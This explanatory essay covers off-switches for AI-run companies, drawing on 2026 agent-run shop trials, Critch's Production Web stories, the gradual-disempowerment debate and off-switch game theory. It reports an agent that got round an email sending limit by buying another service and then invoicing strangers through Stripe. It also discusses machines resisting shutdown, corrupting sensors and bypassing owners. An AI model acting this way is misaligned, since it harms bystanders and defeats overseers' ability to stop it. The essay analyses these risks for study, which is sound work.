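# Off-switches for companies run by AI: whether they would be built, and why they might not be used

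## What an off-switch is for a company run by AI

An off-switch, or kill switch, is any means by which people can halt a running system. It may end one program or cut the electricity to a building full of computers. The idea is much older than computing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that in 1893 the US Congress made railways fit brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed. An automatic stop, such as a household fuse, halts a system when it crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person.

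Since 2025 a few firms have tried letting AI agents run a business. An AI agent uses tools to take actions over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent plans a step, acts through the software it can access, observes the outcome and plans again. An autonomous corporate AI system would be one or more such agents making most of a company's operating decisions, such as what to buy, sell and build and whom to hire. It is a production-maximising system if it pursues more output in practice, whatever goal its makers wrote down. The worry is that such a system could keep producing after people had good reason to want it to stop. Stopping it would depend on its makers having built an off-switch and on someone using it in time.

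Policy debates also use "off-switch" for something larger and different from a way to stop one company's system. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that an off-switch would be the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict work on the most powerful AI systems.

### How far firms had gone by late 2026

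The best-documented AI-run businesses were small, experimental and unprofitable. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the lab signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. After five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much to run.

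People were more involved in these decisions than the shop's billing as AI-run suggests. Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop, and it stepped in several times when Luna's instructions to staff conflicted with labour law. Luna recommended its first dismissal, of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, only after lab staff told it to look up an attendance policy it had written months earlier. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* cites the New York Times for one employee's view that an AI boss with no humans around it would not work.

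Results were similar at a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and AI costs that often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. The most successful trial was also one of the most closely supervised. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a chain of office vending shops in three cities that largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Its agents still needed "a great deal of human support", and Anthropic gave them no means of payment so that a person had to approve each purchase.

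Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a harsher trial with less supervision. The company gave seven leading models $300 each, an unlocked computer, a bank account and 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." They earned nothing. Between them they sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered. Most of the bills came from an agent running on Alibaba's model Qwen 3.8. When it reached its email account's sending limit, it bought a subscription to a second email service. When that service temporarily blocked it, it switched to invoices, which the payment company Stripe emails to customers itself. Bottleneck Labs halted the run and voided the invoices as soon as its staff saw recipients' complaints. Its software had recorded every message and action, so the evidence was available before anyone complained.

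Some firms plan to go further. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that the start-up Skyfall AI wants to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and let its AI run much of it. An established business would bring dependence, meaning the harm that customers, suppliers or the public would suffer if the system stopped, which the trials mostly lacked.

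### The levels at which people can stop it

The holder of an off-switch is the person or body with both the power and the authority to stop the system. For a company run by AI, several people or bodies hold one, and most of them are outside the company.

| Level | Usual holder of the switch | What keeps running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A task | The worker or customer who started it | The agent, which can begin another task |
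| An agent | The firm that deployed it | Other agents, and orders already placed |
| An account (logins, bank card, email) | The firm, its bank or the online service | The agent itself, and its other accounts |
| A model | The model's maker or the cloud company that hosts it | Agents on other models, and copies of the same model elsewhere |
| The servers | The cloud company or data-centre operator | Copies and backups at other sites |
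| The power supply | The site's operator or the electricity network | Equipment on batteries or generators, and every other site |
| The company's legal existence | Its owners, a court or the companies registry | All the software, until someone acts at another level |

Commercial stop products work mainly at the first three levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one called Agent Kill Switch, from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs to continue. MuleSoft, which sells the product, claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

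Many agents come with some control of this kind, though often a crude one. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agent products as of December 2025 and found a pause or stop control in 20. Four products ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, though an undocumented one may have existed. On some business platforms, users could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which a manager with one faulty agent and forty useful ones will hesitate to do.

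Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. Bottleneck Labs had to cancel the invoices separately after stopping the program that sent them. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI argue, in a framework cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), that being able to stop an agent is not enough without a way to reverse its effects. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which would group an agent's actions so that people could reverse them together.

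Dissolving the company, the bottom row of the table, is the weakest off-switch on its own. It ends the company's right to sign contracts and own property, but a court order does not by itself stop the software running on its servers. Some organisations also have no registration to cancel. This can be true of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which uses programs on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep at once) to manage its funds and apply its rules.

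### Why there is no single plug

Luna, the AI that manages Andon Market, depends on a hosted model. The model runs on its maker's or a cloud provider's computers, not on a machine in the shop, and is accessed over the internet. A second company may run the software that stores an agent's notes and connects it to its tools, and other companies may provide its bank account, email and online shop.

Shutting down one of those computers would achieve little, because when one server fails, the cloud company's software sends the next request to another. Ending the agent's own process may also achieve little, because a new process can read the same stored notes and carry on. Even losing a model might not stop the company, since nine of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined let the user choose among models from different makers. In the most extreme case, the company holds its own copy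 of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and its maker cannot switch that copy off remotely.

A firm's control shrinks further once its agents deal with other firms' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A single organisation can stop everything that runs inside it. On a platform with shared rules, each member can stop only its own agents, and on the open internet nobody governs the whole system.

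Nearly all the products in the Agent Index rely on three families of models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so withdrawing a model is one possible off-switch. But a maker that did this to stop one company would also stop every other business that relied on the model. Cutting off electricity has the same problem. The switches with the widest reach do the most damage to bystanders, and the people who control them know the least about what any one customer's agents are doing.

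### Five conditions for a stop that works

A stop works only if the switch exists, someone notices that it is needed, someone has the authority to use it, that person is willing to accept the consequences, and the system then halts. Perez's simplest example is the red button beside an escalator, where any one of these conditions can fail while the other four hold.

1. The installer never fitted a button. A crowd sees the accident and can do nothing about the moving steps.
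2. The button works, but the passenger falls out of sight, or people nearby take the fall for something harmless.
3. The button sits behind a locked cover, and the only person nearby does not have the key.
4. An attendant sees the fall and may press the button, but a sudden halt could throw other riders down the steps, and the attendant waits.
5. Somebody presses it at once. The brake has worn out and the steps keep moving.

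A real accident shows that having a working off-switch is not enough. Early on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two of them briefly pulled at him. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did, and he died ten days later. The button existed, anyone was allowed to press it, and it worked. Only the second and fourth conditions could have failed, and the video cannot show which of them failed in each passer-by's mind.

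An automatic stop does not depend on the three middle conditions. For example, a sensor can stop an escalator when cloth jams the steps, without anyone having to see the jam, have permission to stop the escalator, or have the nerve to do it. But an automatic stop catches only the problems its designers thought to measure.

The record for AI systems so far is poor. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reports of harm from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Cases such as deepfakes and fraud, where a stop had been possible, mostly lacked the legal authority for one, while cases involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% probably overstates the problem, since a stop early enough to prevent harm would seldom lead to a report.

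A stop can fail to happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The switch may never have been built, or it may have been removed. The business may have outgrown it. A button that halts one server may still work, but it no longer stops a business that has spread to three cloud companies. The switch may have been bypassed, as when the Qwen agent ran into a limit on email and sent invoices. Or it may sit unused, like the button at the station. The title of the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, suggests a legal duty to build a switch. Such a duty would help most where no switch was ever built, and least where one exists but nobody uses it.

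### Would a firm build one, and would it press it?

There is a good argument that any sensible firm would build an off-switch, because it protects the firm's own money. An agent with a company card can waste cash faster than any employee. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes what happened when Evan Ratliff joked about a company outing to the agents at his start-up, HurumoAI. They exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours planning it and used up $30 of credit before he shut them down, which he did without a regulator telling him to. MuleSoft sells a kill switch, which suggests that larger firms want the same protection. The argument is strongest where the firm itself takes the loss, and weaker where outsiders are affected, as with the strangers who received Bottleneck Labs' invoices.

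The opposite intuition is that a firm in a race will not press the switch it has. A halt loses sales today, and some of the customers who leave will go to a rival that kept running. The harm that the halt would prevent is uncertain and may fall on other people, and the alarm may be false. An owner could leave the system on without being reckless, simply because they want one more day of evidence. The pressure to keep running would be greater among automated companies that trade with one another, because one firm's halt would interrupt the firms it supplies.

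Both views can be right about the same firm, since the first is about whether a switch exists and the second is about whether its holder will accept the losses from using it. The 2026 trials offer some support for the first view but hardly test the second. The shops made no profit and no rival was waiting to take their customers, so closing for a week would have cost their owners very little.

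## The Production Web: a story in which automated companies are never shut down

The AI-run shops of 2026 provided no evidence of how an owner behaves when a halt would be ruinous. The best-known attempt to think that case through is fictional. On 31 March 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic trader at Jane Street, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* online. "Multipolar" describes a world in which many AI systems and organisations hold power and none dominates. The post contains four versions of a story called the Production Web, in which companies run by AI keep producing until people can no longer survive. Critch wrote them to illustrate a mechanism and took no position on how fast it could run.

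### The story, step by step

In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology firms turn it into "management assistant" software. The software analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle some quarrels without their help. Companies begin to replace managers with it, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that still rely on people to make decisions fall behind, which pushes nearly every industry to automate.

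The most automated companies close deals faster than anyone else, and over time they trade more and more with one another. The early ones are in materials, property, construction and utilities. They are later joined by manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. Together, the companies in this web can supply all their own needs. One of them develops an engineering version of the software, which can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, most of the companies have retired all their human workers on generous terms.

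Each company's working goal is roughly to maximise production in its industry. This goal emerged in the early years, when developers tuned the software to produce the most productive business practices, and nobody explicitly chose it. Goods become very cheap. Because banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the paper trail an audit would need. Even the companies' directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely keeping people content enough not to interfere.

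People eventually agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' sites are everywhere and well defended, people depend on them for basic needs, and nobody can stop the companies. The companies no longer have a reason to please people, and less and less of what they make is useful to anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not, dwindle until humans die out.

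### Four versions of one process

The other three versions change who does what, and in what order.

| Version | What the software takes over first | How the companies pay one another | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Digital currencies, outside the banks | Struggle to follow what is happening |
| 1b | Software engineering, with management later | As in 1a | As in 1a |
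| 1c | Management | Through banks, some of them fully automated | Demand detailed reports, then compete to loosen their rules |
| 1d | Deal-making, by DAOs | A new digital currency called GasCoin | Worry, but act slowly because the DAOs seem to do good |

Critch's point is that all four end the same way. He calls what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it carries on when somebody interferes with part of it, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who performs which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives at the same place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the concept, explains it through markets. Whether an industry has monopolies, unions or regulators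 captured by companies may explain the outcome better than any particular firm's decisions.

In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. When one company slows down, its customers go to a faster one and total output barely changes. This limits what off-switches can do, because most of them stop a single agent, account or company. Critch thinks that shutting down individual companies would not be enough. He adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it. The equivalent for automated companies would be a halt that bound all the competitors at once, so that none of them lost customers by obeying it.

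### Who could have stopped the companies

Stopping is easiest at the beginning, when the software only gives advice and any chief executive could cancel the subscription in an afternoon. But nothing has gone wrong yet, profits are up, and a firm that cancels will fall behind rivals that do not. Customers have even less reason to object, since they are getting better goods for less money and a boycott would mean paying more now to prevent a harm that nobody can describe.

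The directors have the clearest authority of anyone in the story, and Critch describes them as concerned and overwhelmed. A director who proposes a halt has to say what the company is doing wrong, but its operations have become too fast and too complicated to pin down a fault. The director also knows that rivals would take over the orders, so a halt would ruin the company and the water would still run out.

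Critch argues that outsiders who sued the companies would find it difficult or impossible to show harm in court, because the companies' goods are cheap and plentiful. He points to the consumer welfare standard, the test in American competition law that judges a company mainly by its effect on consumers, especially on prices. The companies would do very well on that test. This is one of the weaker steps in the story, because competition law is only one of the laws a factory has to obey. A water authority can refuse a permit to drain a river without proving that prices rose. For the story to work, environmental, planning and safety law must all fail as well, and only version 1c offers a reason why they would.

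The reason is competition between countries. In 1c, governments notice the problem and order the companies and their banks to report what they spend, why, and how it will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or fall behind. Much like the director, a regulator in this position has the power to act, but a rival is ready to profit if it does.

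Version 1c is also the only one in which some people openly ask officials to shut down the web and go back to an economy run by humans. The governments do nothing, because they find no way to shut it down without a civil war against both the companies and everyone who relies on them for the food, housing and power they need to survive.

Early in the story, people could easily stop the companies but see no strong reason to. By the last stage, the case for stopping them is clear to everyone, but the sites are too well defended. The ending depends on people never having both a clear reason to stop the companies and the ability to do so for long enough to act. Critch does not argue for that directly, and it is open to doubt. Companies that can exhaust a planet's fresh water would probably exhaust one region's first, in full view of everyone else, while people still ran most of the world's armies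 and power stations.

### Whether anyone had installed a switch

Critch never says whether the companies' makers installed off-switches. For most of the story, they would have made no difference. The executives, directors and officials who did not act could all have stopped something by ordinary means, such as cancelling a contract or refusing a permit, but had decided against it.

A built-in off-switch would matter a good deal near the end of the story. Without one, officials would have to capture or destroy a factory to shut it down, which is part of why a shutdown in version 1c amounts to war. If they could stop the machines remotely, they would not have to fight them, but they would still have to feed the people who depended on the machines. To do that, they would need a switch with several settings, so that they could, for example, halt new construction while keeping farms and power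 plants running. A switch that could only stop everything would leave them with the same choice as before.

An automatic stop might have done more than directors or lawsuits. A pump that shuts off when a river falls below a set level works even if no director is worried and no lawsuit can be won. But every competitor would have to accept the limit, because a factory with a cut-off on its pumps loses business to one without.

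Even a good switch might not last. In version 1a of the story, software upgrades the management software and robots build the plants. Within a few years, hardly anybody works in the factories, and a switch that engineers fitted to the first generation will be missing from the tenth unless somebody keeps asking for it. A machine whose goal is output may also have a reason to prevent a shutdown, since it produces nothing once it is off. A law that only required a switch at the time of sale would not deal with these problems, because somebody would also have to test the switch later.

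### What a week's delay costs

In Version 1d, the fast version, a fictional company called CoinMart launches GasCoin on day 1 and gives away bargaining software to encourage people to trade in it. Developers use the software to build DAOs, which in the story are far more capable than any real DAO. Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One DAO then moves into housing, and by the end of the year it is building 100,000 free homes a day. Many homeowners, who might have objected to falling house prices, receive free cars and yachts.

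Early in the second year, three of the DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. By Critch's figures, a factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more each day until it uses up its resources and shuts down. As long as none has run out, one factory becomes six after a day, 216 after three days and 279,936 after a week, doubling roughly every nine hours. Even if every factory closed after a single day's work, there would still be 78,125 at the end of the week.

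Suppose the authorities can shut 1,000 factories each morning. If they start after three days, they can shut them all that morning. If they start after four, they shut 1,000 of the 1,296, and the remaining 296 become 1,776 by the next morning. They shut another 1,000, and the day after that they face 4,656. At this rate, they can never catch up once there are more than 1,200 factories, which happens late on the fourth day. Officials who took the full week to decide would need about 280 times the capacity to finish in one morning.

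Nothing that exists grows like this, and Critch offers no engineering to show that anything could. Real factories can expand only as fast as they get materials, machine parts and grid connections. By the same arithmetic, if a company grows by 6% a year, waiting a month leaves the authorities with only about 0.5% more to shut down, so it is sensible for them to wait for better evidence. Waiting another day for evidence becomes dangerous only when the system grows faster than people can decide whether to shut it down.

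### Would a faithful company end up the same way?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want), replied to Critch soon after the post appeared. His main objection was that the story does not explain how the shareholders lose out. A company whose AI faithfully served its owners, he argued, would also automate, join the same trades and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. Competition therefore explains why all the companies produce so much, but not why the proceeds stop reaching people. Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, he expected such a company to work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity.

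Critch answered by describing the boardroom in more detail. At first, the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive and correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act with fewer meetings. It may warn them that its decisions will drift away from what they want, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can get them to stop. Christiano was not persuaded. He saw a system that keeps its directors content while drifting away from what they really want as a textbook case of misalignment, which is what alignment research is meant to prevent.

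Christiano and Critch differ partly over a word, but they also disagree about how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano thinks it costs very little. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%, and estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is nearer a third.) Critch agrees that the long-run cost is small, but he worries about the early years, when a slight edge could let the least careful companies pull ahead in steps too small to prompt any discussion. In the same exchange, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that a race of this general kind would end in human extinction.

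In the boardroom example, the directors gave up their regular meetings to save time, but those meetings were where somebody would notice that a stop was needed. If Christiano is right, honest software would raise the alarm anyway and the directors could still act on it, so the main task is to make the software honest. Critch's view implies that the directors would overrule the alarm, because their company would lose out if it were the only one to heed such warnings. Human managers already do both, and neither man offered evidence about which would be more common among automated firms.

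Another complaint, from an otherwise admiring review beneath Critch's post, is that the story assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a product. Events in 2026 support this objection, since the AI-run shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm put no human competitor under pressure. The reviewer thought more work on the scenarios could fix most such problems. The story only requires that slow adopters eventually fall behind. Still, as long as a slow company keeps its human managers, somebody can notice trouble and has the authority to act on it.

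Others think that the real danger comes from AI systems with bad goals, that a Production Web could not form without them, and that market structure is a distraction. Critch regards the two accounts as compatible, in the way that chemistry and biology both describe a human body. They lead to different remedies, though. People who blame bad goals will want better training and a reliable off-switch on every system, while those who blame competition will want rules that slow every company down together, and will expect individual switches to go unused without such rules. It would be odd to choose only one remedy, since the story is much less plausible if either cause is absent.

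### Other routes to the same place

Christiano published his own version a week later, as *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). It deals with shutdown more directly than Critch's does. AI systems run factories, investment funds and defence procurement in ways people can no longer follow, so people judge them by results and fix problems as they appear. When one factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened, for example, people audit the auditors and add more sensors. For some time they still understand enough to "shut the whole thing down", or at least to leave the new factories idle while experts investigate. But any country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance, and its own AI systems produce good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China did not.

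People in the story then lose the ability to notice what is going wrong. They train AI watchdogs to warn them, but the watchdogs can always find something frightening to report, and people become numb to the warnings. Eventually the machines disable or corrupt the sensors so thoroughly that every report looks perfect, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The means of stopping had existed for years, and the people who held it were frightened enough to consider using it, but they were waiting for a rival to stop too. Christiano did not present this as his forecast. He assumed for the story that alignment would be harder than he expected and that society would handle AI more competently than he expected.

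The idea of companies trading in a circle is older than either story. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. An automated fund buys its shares, and it ends up selling batteries for lorries that carry materials between other automated firms. Each change is profitable, but in the end the firm does nothing that any human wants. In Alexander's smallest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two could supply each other for ever.

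Alexander himself raises the main objection, which is that companies are created to sell to people, or to other companies that sell to people, so nobody would pay to create a loop that served no one. It would have to form by accident, perhaps through a hundred layers of suppliers, each slightly misaligned with the one before. He also imagines an automated ride-hailing service that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a reward to anyone who lends it computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but Alexander thinks it could not destroy the service without arresting every driver and passenger. That seems too strong, because fining a few hundred drivers would probably scare off most of the others, which would effectively stop the service. The police could not do this to a company whose suppliers and customers were all software, because there would be nobody to fine.

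### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed argument of this kind, without the defended factories. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small and reasonable decisions, even if no AI system tries to seize power. These institutions serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does the work, wages disappear and consumers lose influence. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil.

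Human labour is itself a means of stopping things, because workers can strike, officials can refuse to sign, and soldiers can decline to fire. Nobody has to install these off-switches beforehand. A company that replaces its staff with software removes them all at once, usually without regarding them as switches. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because firms that keep strict human oversight will lose to firms that do not. They also expect each loss of human control to make the next harder to resist. Companies that have grown rich through automation can spend the money lobbying against rules that would slow it.

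*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest reply, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. The leading states and AI companies answer to perhaps a few dozen people, who are few enough to reach an agreement and would see the danger coming if they had truthful AI advisers. Because the problem would develop slowly, there would also be time to respond. On this view, the more likely result is that a small group of people holds nearly all the power.

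Defenders of the argument answer that people can own something on paper without controlling it. For example, Britain's tax office collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. Critics reasonably reply that English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, not through a long series of unnoticed steps.

The idea that a few dozen people could agree to stop is only partly reassuring, because they would use the switch when their own position was in danger but might not use it while the companies harmed everyone else. Bottleneck Labs' agents similarly caused more trouble for strangers than for the lab.

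*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, relies on politics instead, arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that those powers could remain in law but lose their force. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Depending on AI, or handing decisions to it for a time, is not enough. By that test, a country that lets software run its ports has not yet lost anything for good, but it would be much closer to doing so once nobody was left who could run a port by hand.

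*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose ground. A financial crash, a war or a shortage of chips could interrupt this process, which would give people an opportunity to stop it while the companies were weak and customers had already begun to look for alternatives.

### Credit Suisse: was one company too intertwined to stop?

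Every one of these stories relies on dependence at some point, and dependence predates AI. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had to decide what to do about Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, which had assets of about 530 billion Swiss francs. Customers were already leaving after years of scandals and losses, and when Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States on 10 March, they began withdrawing money faster than the bank could sustain.

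After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators around the world required the largest banks to have resolution plans for dealing with a failing bank without a taxpayer rescue. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had one ready for Credit Suisse. It would have wiped out the shareholders and converted certain bonds into new shares, so that the bank could open on Monday with fresh capital. A separate emergency plan was meant to keep its Swiss deposits and payments working if the rest of the bank collapsed.

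They used neither. On Sunday 19 March the government announced that UBS, the largest Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs in shares. It used emergency powers to bypass a shareholder vote and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, while the central bank offered very large loans. A few days later the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, told the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that Credit Suisse would not have survived Monday 20 March. Without a solution, she said, payments in Switzerland might have broken down, leaving wages and bills unpaid, and the government expected a worldwide financial crisis. The resolution plan was legally possible, but she thought carrying it out would have caused considerable economic damage.

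So the officials had the means, the authority and an obvious need to act, but much like the governments in version 1c, they were unwilling to accept what might follow. It is still uncertain whether they were right. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed the case in October 2023. It found that the plan had been a workable alternative but had unsolved problems, including how to convert bonds without breaking American securities law. The officials had one weekend to decide, and they did not want to be the first to carry out such a plan on a bank of this size.

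In the stories, the companies are never shut down. The Credit Suisse case supports only the narrower claim that a company others depend on can't be stopped abruptly. The bank still came to an end, with UBS taking over its customers and absorbing its main banking company in 2024. A company run by AI could similarly be switched off after its customers had moved to another supplier, if that supplier had room for them and there was enough time for the move.

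The comparison fails in other respects. The resolution plan was meant to keep the bank open under new owners, so it was never an off-switch in the ordinary sense. Credit Suisse needed the central bank's money to survive the weekend and could not have refused the terms, whereas the companies in the Production Web are prosperous, supply themselves and guard their sites. The danger in the Swiss case was that the bank would collapse. In Critch's story the companies do damage by operating, for example by using up drinking water, so a government that keeps them open to protect their customers makes the eventual harm worse. The Swiss also had UBS, a healthy bank under human management, to take over the customers. If the whole industry has automated, the only company able to do that is another member of the web.

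## The off-switch game: reasons to keep, disable or press a switch

Unlike Credit Suisse, which could not disable the powers that Swiss officials held over it, software that runs a company might be able to disable its own off-switch. A system whose goal is output would have a reason to, because it can't produce anything once it is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that the same reason applies to almost any task and requires no fear of death.

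Russell later helped build a small mathematical model that tests this argument. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found an important exception. A machine that works for a person, and is unsure what that person wants, can do better by leaving its off-switch alone.

### Act, switch off or wait

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan without asking, disabling the switch if necessary. It can also switch itself off, or tell the human the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. She knows whether the plan would be good for her, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot's score is whatever the human gains or loses, and being off scores zero. The robot "prefers" a move only in the sense that it picks the one with the highest expected score.

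Suppose the robot is an AI system running a furniture maker, the human is the owner, and the plan is to open a second factory. The system estimates a 0.6 chance that the new factory would leave the owner better off by 10 and a 0.4 chance that it would leave her worse off by 10.

| The system's move | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
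| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an owner who judges perfectly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting wins because the owner lets the good plan through and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any estimate the robot might hold. If U is the plan's value to the human, waiting beats the robot's next best move by the smaller of two amounts:

- the average gain from good plans, E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), which is 6 here
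- the average loss from bad plans, E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0), which is 4 here

The smaller is 4, the gap between 6 and 2 in the table. Neither amount can be negative, so a robot with a perfect judge never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever the plan might be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure its plan is good scores 9.9 by waiting, compared with 9.8 by acting.

The result depends on the owner having a reason to press the switch. If lightning triggered it at random, a shutdown would carry no information about the plan, and the AI could never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

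### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes mistakes at a rate e, blocking that fraction of good plans and approving that fraction of bad ones. Waiting scores 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) from good plans and loses 0.4 × 10 × e on bad ones, for a total of 6 − 10e. Acting still scores 2, so waiting is better only when e is below 0.4.

That threshold equals the system's own chance of being wrong about the plan. With equal stakes on both sides, the system waits only if the owner errs less often than its own best guess would. A system that is 99% sure needs an owner who errs less than 1% of the time, so the more confident the system is, the more reliable the owner must be. If it is certain what the owner wants, it bypasses her whenever there is any chance she will make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. They give the example of a self-driving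 car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch.

Two papers from 2017 reached similar conclusions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* proves that, unless the human is perfectly rational, the best robot will sometimes disobey orders. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

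How reliable the judge must be also depends on the stakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking scores 40 on average, and asking scores 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. The gain is tiny because a bad booking would do her little harm. If her answer misleads the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. People misspeak, lie and change their minds more often than that, and an owner answering hundreds of requests a day would surely err even more often.

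Neth also doubts that every machine would value the answer. The proof assumes that the robot maximises expected score and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. A machine built to give extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because an answer could mislead it. Revising beliefs exactly also takes so much computation that real machines can only approximate it.

Neth grants that a machine might still defer nearly all the time, but deference is no longer guaranteed, and the model loses much of its appeal without that guarantee. The model was attractive because people could always correct an uncertain machine, so its designers wouldn't have to specify human wishes correctly. If people can err, the designers must instead get the machine's starting beliefs about those wishes right, which may be just as hard.

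### When they see different things

An owner with good judgment may still lack the facts. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the situation. In the main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion program is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

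| Value of running the program | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Computer on version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer on version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old program without asking and waits only with the new one, because running the old program on the wrong version loses only 1, while the new one can crash the computer. Even though both players want the same thing and neither makes a mistake, under the best policy the assistant acts without asking the person half the time.

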